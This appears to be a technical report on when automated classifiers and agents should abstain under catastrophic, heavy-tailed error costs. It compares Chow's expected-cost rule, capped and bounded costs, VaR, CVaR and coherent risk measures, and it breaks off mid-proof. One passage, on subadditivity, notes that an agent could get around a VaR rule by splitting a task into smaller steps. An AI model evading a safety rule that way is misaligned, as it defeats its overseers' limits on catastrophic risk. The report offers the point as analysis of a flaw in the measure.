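# Abstaining when errors can be catastrophic: expected-cost, tail-risk and lexicographic rules

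## The expected-cost rule for abstaining

An automated system abstains when it withholds a decision or an action, whether by declining to answer, falling back on a safe default, or handing the case to a person. Machine-learning researchers study this as "classification with a reject option" or "selective classification". The formal work began with C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, who asked in 1957 when a machine that reads printed characters on bank cheques should reject a character. He returned to the problem at IBM in 1970, and Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow's rule is that the system should abstain when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of abstaining.

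This seems plainly right for cheques, since a misread digit costs a modest and fairly predictable sum. It is less obviously right when a single error could be ruinous, as when a diagnostic system misses a cancer or a software agent deletes the only copy of a company's records. Some alternative rules for such cases depend only on the worst outcomes, and others put avoiding catastrophe ahead of every ordinary cost. To judge whether these rules add anything, we need to know how cautious Chow's rule already is.

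### Deriving the rule

Let x be the input. For a classifier, x might be an image or a set of test results, acting means issuing a label, and an error is a wrong label. For an agent (a system that sends messages, runs commands or moves money), x is the situation and the action the agent would take, and an error is an action that turns out to be wrong. Let p(x) be the probability of error if the system acts on x, c the cost of an error, and d the cost of abstaining. A correct action has zero cost.

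If the system acts, it loses c with probability p(x) and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is

p(x) · c + (1 − p(x)) · 0 = p(x)c.

If the system abstains, it loses d for certain. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when p(x)c > d, or equivalently p(x) > d/c. As long as the choice on one input does not affect the losses on any other, the average loss over all inputs is lowest when the system takes the option with the lower expected loss on each input. The ratio d/c is the Chow threshold, the error probability above which the system should abstain.

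In his 1970 paper, Chow also assigns a cost to correct recognition. With costs W_e for an error, W_r for a rejection and W_c for a correct answer, the threshold becomes (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c). This is the same rule with both costs measured relative to a correct answer, so d = W_r − W_c and c = W_e − W_c. If a correct answer brings a benefit, W_c is negative and d includes the benefit forgone by abstaining, along with the reviewer's time and any delay. Chow describes the losses as negative utility, so they need not be in dollars. A designer who thinks that losing ten million is more than ten times as bad as losing one million can include that judgement in c.

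In *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) set c = 1 for a two-class problem, so the threshold is d. They interpret d as the highest tolerable probability of error on an input. With two classes, a system never needs to abstain if d is above one half, because picking the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

Errors rarely all have the same cost. Chow noted in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Replacing c with c(x), the cost of an error on input x, allows for this. The expected loss of acting is then p(x)c(x), and the threshold d/c(x) varies with the input. If the cost of an error on x is a random amount C, then c(x) is the mean of C given that an error occurs, and nothing else about the distribution of C affects the decision.

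Other papers fix the cost of an error and let the cost of rejecting vary with the input. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, an error always costs 1 and rejecting input x costs c(x). The decisions are the same in both versions because they depend only on the ratio of the two costs. Dividing both costs by c(x) gives a fixed rejection cost of 1 and an error cost of 1/c(x).

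Unequal costs also change which action should be compared with abstaining. Suppose a tumour has a 3% chance of being malignant, missing a cancer costs 100 and treating a harmless growth costs 10. Calling the tumour benign has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3, while calling it malignant has an expected loss of 0.97 × 10 = 9.7. "Benign" is therefore the better label, and the system should abstain if the alternative, such as a further test, costs less than 3. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give the general rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, which is to find the label with the lowest expected loss and then compare that loss with the cost of rejecting. From here on, p(x) and c(x) always refer to the best action available.

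### How cautious the rule already is

If the cost of abstaining is fixed at d = 1, the error probability above which a system should abstain is inversely proportional to the cost of an error. A system with a 0.5% chance of error on some input should act when an error costs 10 or 100, and abstain when it costs 1,000.

How often the rule abstains depends on how many inputs are hard. Chow's 1970 paper works through a case with two equally common classes and a single measurement, which is normally distributed with the same spread in each class. If the two means are four standard deviations apart, a classifier that must always answer is wrong on about 2.3% of inputs. Putting the thresholds into Chow's formulas gives the following results.

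| Cost of an error (d = 1) | Chow threshold | Inputs on which the system abstains | Inputs on which it still errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 39% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 62% | 0.0008% |

So a classifier that would be right almost 98% of the time refuses most of its inputs once an error costs 10,000 times as much as a refusal. This result comes from multiplying probability by cost, without any added safety margin or assumed risk aversion.

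Chow also proves in the same paper that the threshold equals the rate at which extra rejections remove errors. At a threshold of 10%, ten more rejections at the margin prevent one error. At 0.01%, preventing one error takes 10,000 more rejections, which with d = 1 cost 10,000, the same as the error would have cost. If the threshold is lowered further, the rejections needed to prevent an error cost more than the error itself, at least as c(x) measures it.

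This matters most for rare high-stakes inputs, which seldom come up and on which an error is unlikely but very costly. High stakes alone don't justify abstaining on them more often than Chow's rule would, because c(x) already includes the stakes. Anyone arguing for more caution has to show that c(x) is too low or cannot be computed, that p(x) is unreliable, or that expected cost is the wrong thing to minimise. The question throughout this report is whether any of these arguments works.

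### Limits on average risk

Many designers would rather not set a cost for abstaining. As Franc and colleagues point out, the costs of an error and of abstaining can be in different physical units, with no agreed way to convert one into the other. Designers can set a target instead. One option is to cap the average loss on the inputs where the system acts, and have it act on as many inputs as the cap allows. Another is to fix the share of inputs on which it must act, called the coverage, and minimize the average loss on those.

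Franc and colleagues prove that both formulations lead to the same kind of decision as Chow's rule, although they look like different approaches to caution and the cap sounds like a safety guarantee. In each case, an optimal system acts when the expected loss of acting, p(x)c(x), is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. On inputs exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random, acting with a fixed probability, to meet the target. Chow had already shown in 1957 that a threshold is optimal for a fixed rejection rate when all errors count equally.

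With a cap on the average expected loss, the reason is that each input the system acts on adds the same amount to coverage, whatever its expected loss. The system should therefore take the inputs with the lowest expected loss first and stop when the average reaches the cap. Suppose four equally common kinds of input have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and the cap is 0.3. The first three kinds average exactly 0.3, so the system acts on those and abstains on the fourth. Chow's rule makes the same choices for any d between 0.6 and 3. The system acts on the third kind even though its expected loss is twice the cap, because the safer inputs bring the average down. Franc and colleagues give the threshold as the cap plus a non-negative amount that depends on the distribution of inputs. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by two of them, Franc and Prusa,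 derived an explicit relation between the cap and the cost of rejecting.

A cap on average risk is therefore still an expected-cost rule, with an implicit penalty for abstaining. That penalty can also change for bad reasons. Suppose the safest kind of input in the example becomes twice as common and nothing else changes. The first three kinds now average 0.25, which is below the cap, so the optimal system also acts on about 7% of the most dangerous inputs. Those inputs are as dangerous as before, and Chow's rule with d fixed at 1 would still abstain on all of them. For rare high-stakes inputs, a cap on the average can therefore give less protection than an explicit penalty, because many harmless cases can offset a few terrible ones.

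### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule requires c(x) to be finite. Some heavy-tailed costs, whose chance of exceeding a large value falls only slowly as the value grows, have an infinite mean. With such costs, a system that follows the rule abstains whenever an error is possible.

The rule also needs p(x). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the system only has to know which side of the threshold p(x) falls on. That is still difficult when the threshold is 0.01%.

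Bartlett and Wegkamp insist that d, the cost of abstaining, should be known beforehand, and in medicine they expect it to follow from the cost of extra tests and delayed treatment. But Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, find d hard to pin down in applications. They study abstention in prostate cancer diagnosis, where the usual blood test often gives false positives and false negatives. Their theoretical analysis fixes the coverage instead, which is reasonable when a clinic knows how many cases its doctors can review, but this choice still implies a value of d.

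The remaining assumption of Chow's rule is a value judgment that two risks with the same expected loss are equally bad. A certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 1, so the rule treats them as equally bad. Many people do not, and finance and insurance have risk measures that distinguish between them. The two standard measures depend on a tail level β, which sets where the worst outcomes begin. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 1 − β. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of outcomes. With β = 95%, VaR marks where the worst 5% of outcomes begins, and CVaR is the average loss over that 5%.

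| Loss | Mean | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 with probability 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 with probability 1% | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 20 |

In the third row, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 4% chance of losing nothing, for an average loss of 20. VaR is zero there because the chance of any loss is below 5%, and VaR doesn't depend on how large such a rare loss would be. CVaR does depend on its size, but at this level it is the same for the last two rows, even though the worst loss in the fourth is a hundred times that in the third. When β is raised to 99.99%, CVaR becomes 100 for the third row and 10,000 for the fourth, while VaR becomes 100 for the third and stays at zero for the fourth.

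## How heavy-tailed error costs break the threshold

Chow's rule uses only one number from the distribution of error costs, the mean c(x). A designer normally estimates it by averaging the costs of past errors. This works when the worst errors cost a few times as much as typical ones. When a handful cost thousands or millions of times more, the mean depends on errors so rare that the records may contain none.

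### Power laws and the Pareto distribution

A random cost C has a power-law tail if its chance of exceeding a large amount t falls roughly as a power of t:

P(C > t) = L(t) / t^a.

The exponent a is the tail index. The function L varies so slowly that it hardly matters far out in the tail (for any fixed k > 0, L(kt)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows). The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which every cost is at least θ and

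P(C > t) = (θ/t)^a for t ≥ θ.

With a = 2, costs above 10,000 are a hundred times rarer than costs above 1,000. With a = 1, they are only ten times rarer, which exactly offsets their larger size. Each tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, then adds the same amount to the mean, and because the ranges never end, the mean is infinite. When a is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

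Even simple models can have infinite means. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of 1/U, where U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which is a Pareto variable with θ = 1 and a = 1. So if a repair of fixed size proceeds at a random speed U, the expected repair time is infinite, although most repairs finish quickly.

### The Chow threshold for a Pareto cost

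The mean of a positive cost is the area under the curve P(C > t). For a Pareto cost with a above 1, this gives

c(x) = θ + ∫ (θ/t)^a dt (from θ to infinity) = θ + θ/(a − 1) = aθ/(a − 1).

The Chow threshold is d divided by this mean:

d/c(x) = d(a − 1)/(aθ).

The table uses d = 1 and θ = 100.

| Tail index a | Median cost of an error | Mean cost of an error | Chow threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 200 | 0.5% |
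| 1.1 | 188 | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 1.01 | 199 | 10,100 | 0.0099% |
| 1 | 200 | infinite | 0 |

The median error cost is about the same in every row, but the threshold is fifty times lower at a = 1.01 than at a = 2. A designer who looked only at typical errors would see little difference between the two cases.

The formula also becomes very sensitive to a as a approaches 1, because the mean then comes largely from the far tail. Lowering a by 0.01 lowers the threshold by 0.5% when a is 2, and by 9% when a is 1.1. The share of the mean due to costs above t is (θ/t)^(a−1). At a = 1.1, a quarter of the mean comes from errors costing more than 100 million, though only one error in four million is that costly. Estimating a from data is hard, so an uncertainty of 0.1 would not be unusual.

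As long as a is above 1 and the designer knows its value, c(x) already accounts for the heavier tail. When a is 1 or less, the threshold is zero, and the system abstains even if its chance of error is one in a trillion, whatever the cost of abstaining, as long as that cost is finite. It can't learn by trial and error either, because a single trial has an infinite expected loss. No rule could be more cautious, so a designer facing such costs needs a different rule to let the system act at all.

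Abstaining can also lead to a heavy-tailed loss, which creates a different problem. Suppose the system errs on 1% of cases of some kind, the human reviewer who would take over errs on 2%, and the cost of an error is Pareto with a = 0.7 in both cases. The system is the better choice, since its chance of causing a loss above any given amount is half the reviewer's. But both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them gives no answer. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, also model a catastrophic loss as a rare triggering event multiplied by a Pareto loss. They prove that spreading exposure over several independent losses of this kind increases the chance of exceeding any given level of loss. They also note that a risk-averse maximizer of expected utility can't distinguish spreading the exposure from concentrating it, because both have an expected utility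 of minus infinity.

### Evidence of infinite means

These failures matter little when the tail index is well above 1, but many of the estimates that Chen and Wang collect from insurance, banking and engineering are below 1. The last column of the table shows what the estimates would imply for a Pareto cost with d = 1 and θ = 100.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index | Chow threshold |
|---|---|---|
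| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.33% |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Operational losses in banking | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.17% |

Operational losses come from failed processes, staff mistakes and faulty systems, so they and cyber losses are the closest in the list to the damage a software agent might do. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) reports banking estimates based on more than 40,000 losses in eight lines of business. Six of the eight tail indices are below 1, but only two are significantly below 1 at the 95% level. For the other four of those six, the data can't settle whether the mean is finite. According to the paper, infinite-mean models fit its examples better overall, but nobody can be sure that any real dataset came from one.

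Real losses are finite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often describe the data better anyway. They add that a finite average in the records doesn't show that the underlying mean is finite, since every set of records has a finite average. The relevant evidence is whether the average settles down as the records grow.

With a = 0.7, the average cost per error does not settle as errors accumulate. The total cost of n independent errors grows roughly as n^(1/a), so the average grows as n^(1/a − 1), or about n^0.43. The average over 100,000 errors is typically seven times the average over 1,000. A designer who used the average as c(x) would have to cut the threshold to a seventh, and keep cutting it as more errors came in, until losses reached whatever limit exists. I think this argument shows that no sample average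 can be trusted as c(x). But because some limit does exist, the true threshold is above zero, and the designer still has to find it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Uncertainty about the distribution can also make the mean infinite, even if every distribution under consideration has a finite mean. Suppose a designer is certain that a lies between 1 and 2 and considers all values in that range equally likely. The expected cost is then the average of aθ/(a − 1) over the range, which is infinite because aθ/(a − 1) grows so fast as a approaches 1.

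The best-known result of this kind comes from climate economics. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a society that doesn't know how much it will be able to consume in about two centuries. Consumption growth has a known mean but an unknown spread s, which the society must infer from a finite number n of observations. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as one removes any lower bound on consumption, even if growth for a given s has a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, or a bounded one. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything now for a guaranteed unit later.

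The same mechanism applies to error costs. Let the cost of an error be C = e^Y, where Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a known s, the mean cost is e^(s²/2), which is 1.6 when s = 1, 7.4 when s = 2, 90 when s = 3 and about 5 × 10^21 when s = 10. A designer who doesn't know s has to average these means, weighted by the probability of each s. Giving s = 10 a probability of one in a billion adds about 5 trillion to the expected cost.

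More data make large values of s less likely, but not fast enough to keep the expected cost finite. In Weitzman's set-up, the initial weight on s falls as s^(−k) for some k, and after n observations the weight on very large values falls as s^(−(n+k)). However large n is, the mean cost, which rises exponentially with s, eventually grows faster than this weight falls. Averaging over s turns the normal distribution of Y into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost identical in the middle but has power-law tails. According to Weitzman, observations mostly come from the middle of a distribution, so beliefs about the extremes continue to depend on assumptions made before seeing any data.

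A milder version of this argument is sound. A system that is uncertain about s should abstain more often than one that treats its best guess of s as the truth. If s is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the expected cost is 33, whereas using the middle value gives 7.4. With d = 1, averaging over s lowers the Chow threshold from 13.5% to 3%. Computing c(x) properly requires this averaging, but the decision rule stays the same.

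Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming a floor on consumption. He derives the floor from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the "value of a statistical life" that economists use for individuals. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. With the degree of risk aversion he assumes, an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth about 10,000 times as much as at present consumption in the first case and a million times as much in the second. So the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Weitzman argues that any other way of removing the infinity has the same defect, unless strong prior knowledge limits the total damage.

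### The replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that a heavy tail alone does not make expected utility infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that, in a simplified model with a Pareto tail, this happens only if the tail is heavy enough relative to society's aversion to risk.

Error costs involve the same trade-off. Suppose a designer considers large losses disproportionately bad and counts a loss of C as C^r, with r above 1. Then

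P(C^r > t) = P(C > t^(1/r)) = θ^a / t^(a/r),

so the tail index falls from a to a/r. Monetary losses with a = 1.5 have a finite mean. If a loss ten times as large counts as a hundred times as bad (r = 2), the index becomes 0.75 and the mean is infinite. Building risk aversion into c(x) can therefore break Chow's rule even when the losses themselves are well behaved.

Nordhaus then checked whether economic disasters have tails that heavy. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for large ten-year falls in output per person, and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the infinity would require more risk aversion than people normally show. This is reassuring about national economies, but the estimated index for cyber losses is only 0.6 to 0.7, which means a much heavier tail.

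His objection to unlimited disutility applies more widely. If deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion and zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay however small the chance of impact, even 10^(−1,000,000). But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. He finds that with a bound, the expectation is finite even for a fat-tailed distribution, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

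Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the dispute and finds only the objection about utility convincing. Some critics had argued that Weitzman's infinity is irrelevant to policy because it is the value of the first tiny transfer of consumption to the future, and so shows only that society should transfer some larger, finite amount. Millner replies that this assumes the transfer is certain to arrive. If spending to reduce emissions changes only the odds of disaster, expected welfare can be infinitely bad at every level of spending. In one of his examples, damage rises with the square of temperature, and the probability density of a temperature rise T falls as T^(−2) at every level of spending. Expected welfare is then finite only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1.5, and Weitzman considers 2 plausible.

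Millner accepts that other utility functions make the expectation finite. The dispute is then about how bad a catastrophe is, which we can't settle with statistics. He also shows that even if each person's utility is bounded, a vanishingly small group of the most risk-averse people can make the total unbounded when a society adds up the preferences of very different people.

### Putting a cap on losses

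The simplest repair is to assume that no error can cost more than some amount M. For a Pareto cost with a other than 1, the mean of the capped cost is

θ + θ^a (M^(1−a) − θ^(1−a))/(1 − a).

This is finite for every a. The table uses θ = 1 and d = 1.

| Cap M | Mean, a = 2 | Mean, a = 1.1 | Mean, a = 0.7 | Chow threshold, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2.0 | 6.0 | 24 | 4.1% |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 8.5 | 208 | 0.48% |
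| 1 billion | 2.0 | 9.7 | 1,668 | 0.06% |
| 1 trillion | 2.0 | 10.4 | 13,268 | 0.0075% |

The cap M makes no practical difference when a = 2, but when a = 0.7, every thousandfold increase in M raises the mean about eightfold, so the choice of cap largely determines how often the system abstains. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize risk managers who cut off the loss distribution or attach a thinner tail, because the result varies greatly with the method.

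The table also illustrates Pindyck's point about thin tails. In the a = 0.7 column, heavy-tailed errors capped at 1,000 have a mean cost of 24, so the system should be more cautious about an error that always costs 30. If the cap is a million, the heavy-tailed errors have the higher mean, and the system should be more cautious about them.

A cap still works well when it reflects a real limit. Weitzman's exception for limited exposure applies to many automated systems. If an agent can pay bills only from an account holding $10,000, it can't lose more than $10,000 of its owner's money, so that is an appropriate cap to use in the calculation. Designers can also lower the limit. With a = 0.7, cutting the largest possible loss from a billion to a million lets the system act when the probability of error is eight times as high. Restricting what a system can access may therefore be a better response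 to heavy tails than making it abstain more often.

The cap has to cover everyone's losses. Chen and colleagues mention that under limited liability even a risk-averse decision-maker has a finite expected utility, because limited liability caps the decision-maker's own losses. A company with assets of a million can't lose more than that, but its system may do a billion in damage to other people. In the a = 0.7 example, a threshold based on the company's own losses would be eight times too high.

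### Bounded utility as a smooth cap

Instead of limiting the loss, a designer can limit how much the loss counts. A simple way is to count a cost C as

v(C) = CM/(C + M),

which is close to C for small losses and approaches M for very large ones. This is smoother than a cap but gives nearly the same answer. For every C, v(C) lies between half of the capped cost and the whole of it, so its mean does too. With a = 0.7 and θ = 1, the mean lies between 104 and 208 when M is a million, and between 834 and 1,668 when M is a billion. M matters as much as before.

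The function applied to costs has to be bounded. The logarithm of any Pareto-distributed cost has a finite mean, but Chen and Wang explain why taking logarithms isn't a general solution. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility of 1738 gives a finite value to the St Petersburg lottery, a game with infinite expected winnings, but one can easily design another lottery for which the expected logarithm is also infinite.

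Boundedness also has a drawback. If M is a million, a loss of a billion is only 10% worse under v than a loss of ten million. The system also acts whenever p(x) is below d/M, which is one in a million when d = 1, however large the loss from an error might be. On the most extreme inputs, bounded utility therefore makes a system less cautious than ordinary expected cost would. This may be right, as the asteroid example suggests, but it makes bounded utility a poor choice for anyone who wants more caution about catastrophes.

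### Comparing two infinite expected losses

Two options may still be comparable when both have infinite expected loss. The easy case is when one option is less likely than the other to exceed any given level of loss, like the system that errs half as often as its reviewer. Probability theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it doesn't depend on expected losses. It doesn't help with the basic choice between acting and accepting a fixed loss d, because acting usually causes no loss but occasionally causes one far greater than d.

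For harder cases, Chen and Wang adapt the "overtaking criterion" from the economics of long-run growth. Rank the possible losses from each option from best to worst, and let Q(u) be the loss at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected loss is the average of Q(u) over all ranks. If both averages are infinite, one can subtract first and average afterwards. Acting is better than abstaining if

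∫ [Q_act(u) − Q_abstain(u)] du < 0 (from 0 to 1).

If abstaining carries the same risks as acting and also a fee of 5, the difference is −5 at every rank, and the criterion correctly favors acting.

Small differences in risk lead to stranger results. Suppose the system errs with probability p, the reviewer errs with probability q and charges a fee f, and all errors have the same Pareto cost with a ≤ 1. At the worst ranks, the difference is

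θ(p^(1/a) − q^(1/a)) / (1 − u)^(1/a) − f.

Since 1/a is at least 1, the integral of the first term is infinite unless p equals q. The system should therefore hand over whenever the reviewer is even slightly less likely to err, and the fee matters only if p equals q. A criterion meant to rescue expected cost leads to the same choices here as a lexicographic rule, which minimizes the probability of catastrophe first and uses ordinary costs only to break ties.

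Millner finds a similar result in climate policy. He cuts off the temperature distribution at an upper limit, calculates the best policy, and then raises the limit. When expected welfare diverges at every level of spending, the only policy that can emerge as best is to devote all present consumption to cutting emissions.

The criterion is also extremely sensitive to a. Suppose the system errs once in a million cases with a = 0.69, while the reviewer errs in half of cases with a = 0.7, and θ = 1 for both. The overtaking criterion favors the reviewer because the system's tail is slightly heavier. But the system is more likely than the reviewer to exceed a given loss only if that loss is above about 10^570.

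## Value at risk and conditional value at risk for a single input

Either VaR or CVaR can replace the mean in the decision about a single input. Let L be the loss from acting on input x. L equals the error loss C with probability p and zero otherwise. Abstaining gives a certain loss of d, so its VaR and CVaR are both d. The system therefore abstains when the chosen measure of L is greater than d.

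### Value at risk

L exceeds zero with probability p. VaR, the smallest amount that L exceeds with probability at most 1 − β, is therefore zero whenever

p ≤ 1 − β.

The cost of an error doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose β = 0.99, the probability of error is 0.005, an error costs 1,000,000 and d = 1. VaR is zero, so the system acts, although its expected loss is 5,000. Under Chow's rule, it would act only if the probability of error were no more than one in a million.

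More generally, VaR is above d exactly when P(L > d) > 1 − β. A VaR rule therefore limits the chance of losing more than d, regardless of how far the loss exceeds d. With β = 0.99 and d = 1, the system refuses a 2% chance of losing 1.1 but accepts a 0.5% chance of losing a million.

Raising β only shifts the problem to lower error probabilities. At β = 0.999, the system abstains in the million-loss example, but it would accept a 0.05% chance of the same loss, for an expected loss of 500. A designer could instead set β separately for each input. If the cost of an error is fixed, setting 1 − β = d/c makes the system abstain when p > d/c, which is Chow's rule.

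One advantage of VaR is that it stays finite even when the mean loss is infinite, so it lets a system act where Chow's rule would make it abstain on every input. But if the loss from every error exceeds d, the VaR rule abstains exactly when p > 1 − β, whatever the tail index. It is then a probability cut-off with ε = 1 − β, and it avoids the infinite mean by ignoring the size of the loss.

### Conditional value at risk for a fixed cost

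CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels above β:

CVaR_β(L) = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ VaR_u(L) du (from β to 1).

If every error on x costs c, then VaR_u is c at levels above 1 − p and zero below. When p is less than 1 − β, errors make up a share p/(1 − β) of the tail and harmless outcomes make up the rest. When p is larger, the whole tail consists of errors. So

CVaR_β(L) = c · min(1, p/(1 − β)).

In the million-loss example, this is 1,000,000 × 0.005/0.01 = 500,000, and the system abstains.

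Assume that an error costs more than abstaining. If p ≥ 1 − β, CVaR equals c, which is already above d. If p is smaller, CVaR is above d when pc/(1 − β) > d. Both cases reduce to one condition for abstaining:

p > (1 − β)d/c.

The table compares the three thresholds for d = 1 and β = 0.99.

| Cost of an error | Chow's rule | VaR rule | CVaR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
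| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.000001% |

The VaR rule is stricter than Chow's rule for errors that cause small losses and laxer for errors that cause large ones. A designer worried about catastrophe would want the opposite. The CVaR threshold is a hundredth of the Chow threshold in every row, so the CVaR rule makes the same decisions as Chow's rule with d divided by 100.

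So CVaR makes the system more cautious on all inputs, not just high-stakes ones. In Chow's example with two normally distributed classes, switching to CVaR at β = 0.99 raises the share of inputs on which the system abstains from 7% to 39% when an error costs 10, and from 20% to 62% when it costs 100. In the second case, preventing one more error takes 10,000 more abstentions, which cost 10,000 in total and avoid a loss of 100. Someone might accept abstention costs of 100 times the avoided loss to prevent a disaster, but CVaR applies the same ratio to errors that are merely annoying.

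One argument for the premium is that p may be wrong. CVaR equals the highest expected loss that can result from multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor of up to 1/(1 − β), with the probabilities still adding up to one. At β = 0.99, a designer who uses CVaR is in effect applying Chow's rule while allowing for the true probability of error to be a hundred times the estimate. *Risk-Averse Classification* (Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong, 2018) cites this kind of robustness as a benefit of coherent risk measures, which include CVaR. The argument justifies caution if estimates are that unreliable. But it justifies extra caution on rare high-stakes inputs only if the estimates are worse there than elsewhere, and a single β can't express that difference.

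Vitt and colleagues train classifiers with a different risk measure for each class, because people may have different attitudes to different kinds of error. An abstaining system could similarly use a higher β for inputs with higher stakes. With β = 0.99 for ordinary inputs and 0.9999 for dangerous ones, the thresholds would be a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of Chow's. This singles out the dangerous inputs, but only because the designer chose a different β for them, and CVaR provides no basis for choosing those two levels.

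### When the cost of an error is random

One might still expect CVaR to help with heavy tails, since its purpose is to measure them. For a single input, it mostly doesn't. Suppose the cost C is random and p ≤ 1 − β. Every error then falls in the worst 1 − β share of outcomes, along with some harmless outcomes that add nothing to the loss. Averaging over that share gives

CVaR_β(L) = pE[C]/(1 − β) = p · c(x)/(1 − β).

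Only the mean cost of an error matters, just as in Chow's rule.

An error that always costs 1,000 has the same mean cost as one whose cost is Pareto with a = 1.5 and θ of about 333. About 0.6% of the Pareto errors cost more than 10,000, and their cost has no upper limit. If p = 0.001 and β = 0.99, CVaR is 100 in both cases, so the system makes the same decision for any d.

The difference appears when β is 0.9999, because the tail then contains only the worst tenth of errors. CVaR is 1,000 for the constant cost. For the Pareto cost, it is the mean of the worst tenth, which is 1,000 × 10^(1/1.5), or about 4,640. If abstaining costs 2,000, the system acts under the constant cost but abstains under the Pareto cost, accepting a cost of 2,000 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

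This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Take any two cost distributions with the same mean c(x), and suppose abstaining costs less than c(x). If p ≤ 1 − β, the two CVaRs are equal. If p > 1 − β, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst (1 − β)/p share of errors, which is at least c(x) for both distributions, so the system abstains either way. The shape of the tail can therefore change the decision only when abstaining costs at least as much as an average error. High-stakes inputs are normally the opposite case. (The result is different when CVaR applies to the total loss over a population or period.)

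If E[C] is infinite, CVaR is also infinite for every β below 1 and every positive p. Capping the loss makes CVaR finite, but when p ≤ 1 − β, CVaR is proportional to the mean and therefore just as sensitive to the cap. Switching to CVaR doesn't help a designer who couldn't choose a cap for Chow's rule.

### Coherent risk measures

Perhaps another measure would do better. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure ρ should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For losses, the properties are:

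- **Monotonicity:** if one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as large.
- **Translation:** adding a certain loss k adds k to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two losses together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Because of the translation property, a designer can still measure every cost relative to a correct action, as in Chow's rule, without changing the decision.

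CVaR has all four properties, while VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose an agent's task has ten steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a disaster costing a million, and β = 0.99. VaR is zero for each step, so an agent that applies the rule step by step completes the task. But the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, and VaR for the whole task is a million, so an agent could get around a VaR rule by dividing its work into smaller pieces.

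Heavy tails make VaR's problem with subadditivity worse. VaR is subadditive for jointly normal losses at levels of one half or more, but Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses with infinite means, the VaR of the total is at least the sum of the separate VaRs at every level.

### Why coherent measures become infinite

No coherent risk measure can give a finite value to every heavy-tailed loss. Delbaen's *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (2000) proves this for any atomless probability space, where every event of positive probability can be divided into less probable ones. The proof uses functional analysis, but repeated halving gives a more elementary one.

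Suppose ρ is coherent, so a certain loss of 1 has risk 1. Divide the possible outcomes into two equally likely halves. The certain loss is the sum of two losses, one for each half, equal to 1 on that half and 0 elsewhere. By subadditivity, their risks sum to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2. Keep that half, divide it into two equally likely parts, and repeat. After n divisions, the remaining event has probability 2^(−n), and a loss of 1 on that event has risk at least 2^(−n).

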